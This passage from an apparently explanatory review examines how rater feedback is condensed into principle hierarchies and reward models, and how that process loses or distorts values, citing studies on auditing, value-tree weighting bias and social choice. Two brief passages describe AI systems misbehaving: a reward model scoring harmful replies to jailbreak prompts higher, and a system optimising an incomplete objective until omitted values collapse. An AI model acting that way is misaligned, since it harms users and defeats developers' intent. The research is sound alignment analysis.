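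The gap between 80.5% and 72.2% is therefore the fairest measure of how differently the models read principles. Much of that gap comes from one weak model, GPT-5.4 nano, which agreed with the others only 65–67% of the time. Leaving it out raises average agreement between models to about 75%. DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4o agreed with each other 78–80% of the time, nearly as often as a single model agrees with itself. All six models are small or old by present standards, and stronger ones may well read principles more alike. A developer who writes checks with a large model and applies them with a cheap one should still expect the checks' meaning to shift.

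An auditor should therefore test a hierarchy's text together with the model that applies it and the rule that combines the verdicts, rather than certify the text alone. Clifford and colleagues ask researchers to report all three parts, and a developer who replaces the judge model should repeat the audit. People can also use the pairs on which models or rules disagree to find where the text is vague before anyone trains on it.

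### What better wording fixes

ICAI+ is designed to reduce the vagueness by improving the principles before anyone selects them. A language model proposes candidates as before, and an annotator tests each one on up to 100 training pairs. After 20 or 50 pairs, depending on the set-up, the software drops any principle that covers fewer than 2–4% of them. In most set-ups it also drops principles with precision below 55% and sends those between 55% and 65% back for rewriting. The language model receives pairs on which the principle succeeded and pairs on which it failed, then writes a version with better conditions or exceptions. The new version goes through the same test.

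The original method produced principles such as preferring the answer with more specific hashtags. A principle from ICAI+ favours actionable steps "unless the prompt explicitly requests general concepts or product recommendations". The median principle from the original method covered less than 8% of the training pairs in 16 of the 18 combinations. With ICAI+, it covered more than 15% in 17 of the 18.

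Higher coverage helped the voting rules much more than the judge. Majority vote improved by 3.9 points on held-out pairs, while the judge improved by 1.0, which is within the margin of error. Agreement between them rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. The share of pairs that both got right rose from about 49% to 54%, while the share that both got wrong stayed at 24%. Better wording mostly helped majority vote decide correctly on pairs that the judge could already get right.

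This still helps an auditor, because a developer can now use a transparent rule and lose less than a point of accuracy. Rewriting the principles also seems to help beyond filtering them. Majority votes among ten rewritten principles did significantly better than votes among ten that passed the filter unchanged.

Adding principles beyond 20 to 30 brought almost no further improvement, and on Chatbot Arena it lowered accuracy because weaker principles outvoted better ones, as the paragraph check does in the invented example.

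ICAI+ barely changed how much models agreed on what a principle means. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they favoured the same answer 73.0% of the time, up from 72.2%. Agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. A principle with exceptions gives a model more to interpret, and GPT-5.4 nano had the most trouble. The exceptions also make a list slower for people to read, which is a drawback for a method meant to be legible.

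### Auditing the feedback itself

A hierarchy that accurately summarises bad feedback would pass every test described so far. Catching this problem requires examining the preference data, which researchers have done both with and without a list of values chosen in advance.

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, built their list of values from papers in nine journals of philosophy, ethics and the study of technology. The list has seven headings, including information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, and justice and rights. Five annotators used it to label 6,501 examples from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers (HH-RLHF). On 200 examples that all five labelled, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to label the rest of that dataset and two other datasets. People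 who checked 500 of its labels found 84% correct.

Wisdom and knowledge was the largest category in all three datasets, making up 34% of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, 67% of a dataset of GPT-4 answers and 78% of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. Justice and rights was the smallest, at 1.76%, 0.17% and 0.04%. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on this data will handle questions of justice poorly, a reasonable concern if the models have hardly any examples to learn from.

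The value labels seem to describe what users asked about more than what raters preferred. In HH-RLHF, wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the preferred answers and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights for 1.76% of both. If a value is equally common in both groups, its frequency can't show whether raters liked it. In one example filed under wisdom, a user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel. The user may be seeking knowledge, but the assistant doesn't provide it, because it names the United States military as a whole instead of a branch.

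The set-up may have made this worse. The classifier read at most 128 tokens (pieces of words) of each example. The preferred and rejected versions usually differ only in the last reply, so in a long conversation the classifier may never have reached the difference. For WebGPT, the researchers classified the first answer listed in each comparison, whether or not raters had preferred it. *Value Imprint* is therefore better evidence about the topics in a dataset than about its raters' values. The most useful finding for a developer, that some preferred answers insulted women, came from reading the examples by hand.

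A preset list also can't reveal anything its makers didn't think of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features without such a list. They subtract the embedding of one answer in a pair from the embedding of the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 ways paired answers commonly differ. On average, four are active for each pair.

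A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in plain words. To test the description, another model uses it to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the labels correlate significantly with the feature. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how strongly the feature favours A, ℓ is the difference in length, and α is a constant. The fitted β measures how the feature relates to the choice between answers of similar length.

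The features differed sharply across seven datasets. In LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the strongest effect the researchers report for that dataset. In HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Reddit users liked informality and jokes, which raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked. A developer who pools these datasets and extracts one hierarchy would get headings that average over opposite preferences.

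The method also separates what a dataset can measure from what its raters prefer. If both answers in every pair advise seeing a pharmacist, no feature will pick up that advice and no rater can express a preference for it. A safety check would have zero coverage and zero contribution on this data, so an auditor might delete it even though raters could care about it a great deal. When coverage is low, an auditor has reason to look at how the developer produced the answers before deciding that a value is unimportant.

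Movva and colleagues tested the features' predictions on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The features scored 0.672 on average and a trained reward model scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In a dataset where raters had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The researchers also relabelled harmful LMArena examples that the refusal feature had exposed, which improved safety on RewardBench 2 by a reported 37% with no loss of overall performance.

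The features correlate with the choices, but Movva and colleagues don't claim that the features caused them. The method also misses factual accuracy, because embeddings probably don't encode whether an answer is correct, and the researchers removed questions with objectively right answers where they could. It therefore suits an audit of tone, refusals and opinions better than one of medical advice.

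### Letting people correct the result

Once an audit has found something odd, somebody has to decide whether to change it. The best evidence on what happens when people edit a model's conclusions comes from *From Weights to Words*. Its method finds the named dimensions in five stages:

1. Software samples 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model gives five reasons for choosing each option.
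3. It condenses the reasons into dimensions, each with a name and a description of both ends. For example, privacy runs from public to private.
4. It judges which option in a pair is higher on a dimension, twice with the order swapped, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into a score for each option.
5. A regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best matches those scores.

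With a direction for each name, the software can change the right weight if a person removes "You prioritize moral integrity" from the description of her preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan for their two experiments. In one, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable action in 20 moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose between films 20 times. Each experiment had three groups. The first only made choices. The second also saw three inferences after each choice and could affirm or remove each one. The third could move each inference along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

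A small preference model then learned each person's weights, θ, by minimising

prediction error + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The second term keeps the weights small. In the third term, θ̄ contains the weights that the person's edits imply, and μ controls how strongly those edits affect the result. When μ is 0, the edits have no effect. To measure accuracy, the researchers repeatedly left out one of a person's choices and predicted it from the others.

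| Comparison | Moral dilemmas (points) | Films (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Affirming or removing inferences, against no edits | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Moving inferences along a scale, against no edits | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Naming the dimensions helped more than letting people edit them. The random directions are a weak baseline, since they weren't chosen to relate to films or ethics. But the named dimensions also matched or beat the same number of directions chosen by a standard statistical method to capture the most variation, so making the model readable didn't reduce its accuracy in that comparison.

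The edits helped in three of the four cases, and the −0.7 in the fourth is too small to distinguish from no effect. These gains depend on choosing μ well. Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned it on some participants and tested it on others. At the settings the software used during the experiments, the gains from edits were 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 for films, and only the 1.8 was statistically significant. The researchers recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method on a new kind of choice. Edits helped most after only a few choices, and less as choices accumulated.

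Participants preferred the summaries that included their edits in every case, even for films, where affirming or removing inferences had not improved predictions. People may simply like a description that they helped to write. They may also know things about themselves that 20 film choices don't reveal, in which case the accuracy measure is too narrow. Either way, approval can differ from measured accuracy, so an audit should report both. This difference is also a reason for caution about the high share of participants who called the moral graph fair.

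In these experiments, people corrected a model of their own preferences, so the corrections could be tested against their own choices. Edits to a shared hierarchy are harder to judge, because one person's edit changes the standard for everyone. The auditor can at least rerun the measures after each edit. If somebody deletes the check for one-paragraph answers and accuracy on held-out choices rises, the deletion is easy to justify. If accuracy falls, the raters did favour short answers and the editor thinks they shouldn't have. The developer then has to decide whose judgement to follow and record the reason next to the check.

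## What is lost when feedback is condensed

An audit can show that a hierarchy gets choices wrong, but the repair depends on where the mistake came in. If raters never wrote a reason down, the builder has to ask them for it. If a language model deleted an exception while summarising, the builder can restore it from the raw comments.

### One comment on its way to a heading

Suppose a rater picks Reply B in the prescribed drug example and writes: "A doesn't know which drug she takes but tells her she can stop, and some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. If she had asked about throat lozenges, I'd have picked A." The rater also disliked B's unexplained pharmacological term, but she doesn't mention it because it didn't change her choice.

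The table follows her comment upwards. The example is hypothetical, but each change in it is one that a real method could make.

| Level | Text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | As above | Her dislike of the jargon never reaches the page |
| Criteria | "Admit it if you don't know which drug the user takes" and "If stopping could be dangerous, send the user to a professional first" | Nothing important |
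| Selection | Only the criterion about seeing a professional | Software drops the admission of ignorance as a near-duplicate of "State your assumptions", which came from a programming question |
| Check | "Recommends a professional in a warm, supportive tone" | The condition about danger disappears, and a tone that nobody asked for appears |
| Heading | "Responsible guidance" | The text no longer settles any particular case |

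Suppose a user asks whether she can stop taking throat lozenges. One reply says yes, once her throat feels better. The other warmly suggests that she see a doctor first. The check favours the second reply, although the rater wrote that she would want the short answer.

The complaint about jargon is the hardest loss to repair because it was never written down. The record is even misleading, since a fault in the winning answer looks like one of its merits. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* argues that using preferences as a stand-in for values can reduce complex ideas to binary choices, and this is a small example. If the rater regularly picks the plainer of two answers in other comparisons but never mentions plain language, she probably has a reason that she isn't writing down. The method of Movva and colleagues, which finds features that predict choices without needing a preset list,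 could detect this pattern, but only the rater can say whether she stands by the reason behind it.

A builder can check whether the dropped criterion was redundant by applying it and its supposed duplicate to the same pairs of answers. If the two criteria ever favour different answers, they aren't duplicates. For example, if a model doesn't know what a drug is, the reply "I'm assuming you take a standard dose" meets a criterion for stating assumptions but not one for admitting ignorance.

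Rarity is a harder problem than redundancy. *Inverse Constitutional AI* drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, so it would drop a principle about stopping a drug if those questions made up 1% of a dataset, or five pairs in 500. The filter is reasonable because a principle that predicts no better than chance still has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five pairs right. If a builder tests 500 such principles on five pairs each, about 16 will get every pair right. But the filter also removes rare values that are real. Collecting more pairs on the same topic helps separate the two, since a principle that works no better than chance would get at least 17 of 20 new pairs right only about once in 780 attempts.

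A builder can detect a lost condition by testing a check separately on cases that meet the condition and cases that don't. If "recommends a professional" matches 90% of human choices about prescription drugs but only 30% about lozenges, the condition should be restored. The check's average precision over all medical questions would hide this difference. When Clifford and colleagues rewrote principles to restore exceptions, the principles were slower to read and models agreed slightly less about when they applied.

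A builder can test whether the summarising model added the supportive tone by removing every mention of tone from the comments before giving them to the model. If the phrase still appears, it comes from the model. Such additions are easy to miss because they usually sound harmless. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, replacing human annotators with synthetic data and judge models could also remove ways to contest a model's values. In this example, someone who reads only the finished check could not know that there was anything to contest.

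A heading is too vague if people who see it without its checks disagree about which reply it favours. For example, "Responsible guidance" could favour a reply that sends the user to a doctor or one that saves her a pointless visit. A vague heading does little harm when it only labels a group of checks, but if a judge model has to decide a case from the heading alone, it will rely on its own preferences.

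### Why training makes an omission worse

A missing check often does little damage when a hierarchy is only used to rank existing answers. Careful answers tend to be good in several ways at once, so a check for clear advice will often pick an answer that also has the right warning, even if no check covers warnings. Training can make these qualities stop occurring together, because the model can learn to write answers that do well only on the listed checks.

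Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and an AI system receives an objective that mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. They assume that:

- The person's utility, U, is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state of the world s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
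- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The system's objective rises with every attribute it mentions, and the system keeps improving its score until it approaches the highest feasible one.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

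A minimum may be acceptable, so this result alone doesn't show that the person ends up worse off. The second theorem shows that she does when, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure compactness. Under this condition, for any u, however low, utility eventually falls to u or below if the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for some incomplete objective.

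For example, suppose a reply is limited to 100 words, with x words on the answer and y on warnings, so x + y ≤ 100. The user's utility is √x + √y, so each extra word on either part adds less value than the one before. The starting model uses 20 words on the answer and 80 on warnings, and a developer trains it on the answer alone.

| Words on the answer | Words on warnings | Utility |
|---|---|---|
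| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Moving the first 30 words from warnings to the answer helps the user, and moving the next 30 cancels the gain. Moving any more leaves her worse off than before training, even though the score keeps rising. A developer who tested the model only at the start of training would conclude that the objective worked. If every reply had to keep at least 40 words of warnings, training would end with 60 words of answer and 40 of warnings, for a utility of 14.07, and the user would still be better off than at the start. Even without that minimum, her loss is limited because a reply can't contain fewer than zero words of warnings.

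Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Total utility rises at first, levels off and eventually falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two of the four they include.

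### Updating the objective

Their main remedy is to change the objective repeatedly. It relies on each attribute's sensitivity, the gain in utility per unit of the shared resource:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the example, the sensitivity of the answer is 1/(2√x). At the start it is 0.11, compared with 0.06 for warnings, so an extra word in the answer does about twice as much good as one in the warnings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the objective contains the J most sensitive attributes, any improvement in the score is also a real improvement, as long as the world stays close to its current state. The person then looks at the new state, recalculates the sensitivities and issues a new objective.

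If the developer checks after every ten words, the answer part of the reply grows from 20 words to 30, 40 and then 50. The two sensitivities are then equal, and she stops. If she checks only after every 40 words, the reply jumps to 60 words of answer and 40 of warnings. Warnings are now more sensitive, so the next objective moves 40 words back to warnings, and the reply returns to 20 words of answer. Updating works only if the system changes little between checks.

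The system also has to be efficient: it must take resources from a missing attribute only when it spends them on the objective. Otherwise, it might remove nearly all the warnings to improve the answer slightly. Switching it off immediately would then give the person the best guaranteed outcome.

Another remedy is to hold the missing attributes constant, so that every gain on a suitable objective is a real gain. Combining this with updates to the objective leads to the best feasible state, if each new objective contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the system holds the rest constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The RLHF penalty that keeps a model near its starting point is a rough way to do this, since it limits changes of every kind.

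The updating remedy has an important limit for hierarchies. The person in the model knows her full utility function, but the objective is too short to include all of it. She can notice that warnings have become scarce and put them back in the objective. A developer whose raters never mentioned jargon cannot compute a sensitivity for it. He would need to collect new choices on the trained model's answers and hope that the jargon has become bad enough for someone to complain.

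The theorem probably overstates the danger for language models in practice. Some values don't compete, since a reply can often become more polite without becoming less accurate. Training stops long before the score reaches its maximum, and a judge model may penalize an obvious fault that no check covers. But the direction of the effect seems right. Bell and colleagues trained one model on a constitution with little about safety and another on their grounded constitution, and the first gave harmful suggestions far more often.

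### How the shape of a tree changes the weights

A complete hierarchy can still misrepresent what people care about, because the way its builder divides the values affects how much each one counts. Decision analysts have studied this effect since the 1980s. They help people choose between options such as power plants by arranging their goals in a value tree and asking them to weight the goals numerically. In flat weighting, people weight all the lowest-level goals at once. Hierarchical weighting has them weight the headings first and then the goals under each heading, and the analyst multiplies each goal's weight by its heading's weight.

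Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people trees with three objectives and varied the number of attributes describing them from three to six. The more detailed parts of the tree got significantly higher weights. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker with those that inferred the weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues think spelling a value out makes it come to mind more easily.

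Splitting a value into parts can greatly change the weight people give it. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) reports average weights from an experiment with two branches, one divided into two parts and the other into four. The four-part branch got about half the total weight when people judged the branches whole, but 0.64 when the weights of its parts were added up. These averages don't describe everyone, though. One participant gave that branch nearly the same weight in both versions, 0.77 and 0.79. Splitting a value lowered its weight for some people, and *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) adds that changing the tree can alter the order in which people rank the attributes.

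Training may help people avoid this bias, but perhaps not the people whose values a developer most wants to know. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested instruction and training in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but nearly all of the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave a value grew in proportion to the number of parts it had.

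One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* builds a correction on this idea and finds support for it in weights from employees of an electric utility. As a simplified example, suppose someone's true weights are 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for clarity, but she moves only halfway there from an equal split and reports 0.6 and 0.4. If the builder then divides clarity into three equal checks and asks her to weight all four items together, she starts from 0.25 each. Moving halfway again, she gives safety 0.475 and each clarity check 0.175, so clarity totals 0.525 and outweighs safety even though her values haven't changed.

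Hierarchical weighting avoids some of this problem but causes others. *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models* (Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John, 1987) reports an experiment in which 37 non-experts used both methods to judge three energy options: nuclear power, coal, and geothermal power combined with conservation. The hierarchical method produced higher ratios between the weights of important and unimportant attributes. This can happen because weights are multiplied down the hierarchy. If someone divides every pair 0.7 to 0.3, the main check under the main heading gets 0.49 and the lesser check under the lesser heading gets 0.09, a ratio of more than five to one, although each comparison was only about 2.3 to one.

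Stillwell and colleagues also found that people who favoured different energy options largely agreed about the weights. But the common model built from their answers fitted the overall judgements of conservation supporters and generally contradicted those of nuclear power supporters. People can therefore agree on a value tree that mispredicts some of their judgements. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose because participants gave socially desirable weights or ignored how much the options differed on each attribute.

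These were experiments, but *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) found a related effect in real decisions. It covers 61 environmental and energy cases, and nearly all of those with a clear method were hierarchical. In its example, seven equally important checks are split between two headings, with two under one and five under the other. The larger heading should get 2.5 times the weight of the smaller. If people give each heading half the weight, each check under the smaller heading counts for 0.25 and each check under the larger one for 0.10.

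Marttunen and colleagues compared the largest and smallest branches in 103 sets of weights from 23 cases with lopsided trees. In 71% of the sets, the items in the smallest branch had the higher average weight. They also looked at 20 sets in which the top-weighted item was under a heading that didn't have the highest weight. In 17 of these, the item was in the smallest branch. Some of the differences may be genuine, because nobody knows what weights the participants would have given without a tree.

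Flat weighting tends to favour values with many checks, while hierarchical weighting tends to favour individual checks under headings with few checks. Giving each heading the same number of checks doesn't solve the problem, because headings may differ in importance. The HelpSteer3 hierarchy in Auto-Rubric has four checks under each heading, so counting checks would give fidelity to a story as much influence as factual accuracy.

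Auto-Rubric leaves the weighing to a judge model, and the experiments with people don't show whether such models have the same bias. A builder could test this by splitting one check into three that together mean the same as the original, then counting how many verdicts change. For the two replies about the drug, the three clarity checks are enough to make Reply A win a simple count.

### The case for a short description

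Condensing may also have a benefit. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, argues that people's values are learnable only because evolution compressed human motivation into a few dimensions. If thousands of independent considerations drove behaviour, nobody could collect enough examples to infer them. On this view, the inconsistency of human values would be good news, because we would expect compression to produce it.

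The post bases this on a formula by Abbeel and Ng for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The number of demonstrations, m, is sufficient if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features the reward depends on, γ sets how far ahead the expert plans, ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With the post's values of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

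| Planning horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Going from 1,000 features to ten cuts the number of demonstrations by a factor of almost 180. But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and the post treats it as the necessary number. Another method might need far fewer, so the 21 billion figure doesn't show that complex values are impossible to learn. The formula also assumes that someone has already listed the features, and making that list is the step where a hierarchy loses values.

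A better argument for short descriptions concerns raters' mistakes. A rater who is tired or clicks the wrong button leaves a record that looks like any other choice. Unlike a list with a separate principle for every pair, a list of ten principles can't fit all of these mistakes. In one set-up that Clifford and colleagues tested, the typical principle fitted only two training pairs, and the principles did little better than chance on new ones, so deleting such principles would mostly remove noise.

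The post's own evidence comes mainly from studies of what goes on inside models. It quotes *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, which looked for the directions along which preference data vary most. Among the top 100 of 2,048 directions, most of those that predicted preferences well ranked in the first 40. The post also quotes *Alignment is Localized*, in which four directions that accounted for about 15% of the variation reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training.

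These results suggest that ordinary preference training changes a model in only a few ways, but they are weaker evidence that people have only a few values. A value that matters in one conversation out of a thousand contributes almost nothing to the variation in a dataset, so a method that ranks directions by variation will put it near the bottom, even if a mistake in that conversation could kill someone.

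A commenter on the post objects that a model may well have a single internal direction for goodness, but the direction is useful only because the rest of the network already contains the concept. The model probably has a direction for elephants too, and nobody could explain elephants to an alien with one number. Another commenter replies that the concept must still be fairly compact, since a model that fits in about eight gigabytes represents goodness reasonably well along with everything else it has learned. That is a fair point about models, but a page of principles holds far less information than eight gigabytes.

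The results for Auto-Rubric fit the objection. The same HelpSteer3 hierarchy helped Qwen3-8B far more than it helped Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker judge. A short list seems to work by pointing to values that a model has already learned, so its length is weak evidence of how complex those values are.

### Telling noise from values

The post proposes a way to test whether people's values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of people's choices should improve quickly with more comparisons and level off after about 150. Clifford and colleagues found something similar when they added principles instead of comparisons. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 20 to 30 principles. But accuracy can also level off because the method has found everything it can.

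The 32 features of Movva and colleagues predicted choices less accurately than a trained reward model did. Because no model can predict random slips in choices it hasn't seen, at least part of the difference must be a regular pattern that the features missed rather than noise.

However, a regular pattern in raters' choices may not reflect a value. Raters may consistently pick longer answers and, when asked, say that length shouldn't matter. A summary that leaves length out will predict their choices less accurately but serve them better. The rater's exception for throat lozenges would predict her choices, and she would defend it, so removing it loses a value. The builder can safely drop anything that doesn't predict new choices and that no one defends.

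The most difficult case is a value that people defend but that doesn't predict their choices. They may profess it without acting on it, or the pairs of answers they compared may never have tested it, as when both answers always recommend a pharmacist. New pairs that differ on that point would show which explanation is right.

A builder could run these tests on a sample of what the summary left out. Testing 50 discarded criteria on 20 new pairs each would require 1,000 comparisons, plus some time to ask raters about the results. That is feasible, but it is about 14 times the 70 pairs Auto-Rubric used to build its hierarchy, so much of the apparent reduction in data comes from skipping this check.

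## When the people behind the feedback disagree

A value can disappear from a hierarchy because most other raters want something else, even if the people who hold it defend it and always choose by it. Suppose 100 people compare the same pairs of replies, each pair with one blunt and one gentle reply. Ninety people always pick the blunt reply and ten always pick the gentle one. The principle "prefer the gentler reply" applies to every pair, but its precision is only 10%. Clifford and colleagues use a threshold of 55% in most of their set-ups, so they would drop this principle and keep "prefer the blunter reply", which has a precision of 90%.

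In an audit, the resulting hierarchy would reproduce 90% of the choices, far more than most real hierarchies do. But it would reproduce 100% of the majority's choices and 0% of those made by the other ten raters. Adding a condition or an exception to the gentle principle wouldn't fix this, because the two groups disagree about the same pairs.

Precision also counts the ten people's choices as errors, just as it counts accidental clicks. Someone who clicks at random would pick the gentle reply about half the time, while these ten pick it every time. A builder can see this pattern only if the dataset records who made each choice.

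Forcing raters to pick one winner can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark replies to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging three replies to each prompt. Their example of the problem is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to most of the three raters, so keeping only the winner would discard at least one of these.

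That figure is weak evidence of cultural disagreement. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Participants' written reasons provide the evidence that discarded replies reflect local or cultural viewpoints. Asking what people would accept is still useful, because it shows whether the ten find blunt replies unacceptable or just second best.

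### When every check passes but most people object

Another problem arises when people agree on the checks but disagree about whether an answer meets them. Suppose that an answer about a prescribed drug is acceptable only if it is both honest about what it doesn't know and easy to follow. Three people judge Reply B:

| Person | Honest? | Easy to follow? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
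| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben objects to the unexplained medical term, and Carla thinks the admission of ignorance is an excuse. Each check passes by two votes to one, so a builder who takes a vote on each check would accept the reply, but one who takes a vote on the final verdict would reject it because only Ana accepts it.

This is the discursive dilemma, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in 2002. They proved that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it lets each person hold any consistent set of opinions and treats all people alike and all propositions alike.

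Longer lists allow more extreme cases. If 20 people judge an answer that must pass 20 checks, and each person fails it on a different check, then the answer passes every check with 95% support, but nobody accepts it.

If people vote on each check, the developer gets reasons that match the decision, but most people may reject the decision itself. Voting on final verdicts follows what most people wanted, though that majority may not share any set of reasons for it. Final verdicts seem the safer test for training a model, because users receive whole answers. A developer who relies on votes on checks should therefore also ask people to judge a sample of complete answers, and look for cases where the two methods give different results.

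### Direct fine-tuning also takes a vote

Training a reward model on the choices doesn't avoid these problems. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives:

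Borda(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over every other answer b

Suppose 60 raters rank a blunt reply first, a gentle one second and a rambling one last. Another 40 rank the gentle reply first, the rambling one second and the blunt one last.

| Reply | Against blunt | Against gentle | Against rambling | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
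| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the blunt reply to each of the others, but the gentle reply has the highest Borda count. A reward model fitted to these choices would predict about a 58% chance that a rater prefers the gentle reply to the blunt one, although only 40% do. If the developer had left out the rambling reply, which nobody ranks first, the reward model would have scored the blunt reply higher, and the model trained on those scores could have learned to write that one instead.

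The majority could also win by lying. If all 60 said they preferred the rambling reply to the gentle one, the gentle reply's count would fall to 40% and the blunt one would come first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

The Borda count favours a minority in this example, but it can also harm a minority that has a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 20% of users gain 10 points from hearing about the grant and 80% lose one point, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. Mentioning the grant is therefore better on average, yet 80% of the choices go against it.

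A comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, so none of them is neutral. It also notes that voters in an election choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write countless answers and changes as it trains. The Borda result is therefore only an approximate guide to real training.

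One remedy that needs no written principles is to train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. On pairs of replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. Judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is a good trade when the objection is about safety, but if the objection is about tone, the same approach could give a small group something close to a veto.

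### Counting support across groups

A builder can also score written principles by whether every group supports them, instead of by how many people do. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* with 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but it left out people entirely unfamiliar with generative AI.

On Pol.is, participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The published group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to 1,094, which doesn't match the reported sample size.

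Huang and colleagues scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, the product of the estimated agreement rates in each group:

GAC = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The cut-off of 0.723 gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one scores 0.72, so it just misses the cut-off even though about 86% of participants agree with it.

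*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is not quite accurate, because under the formula even a large majority can't pass a statement that the other group rejects. But this protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group.

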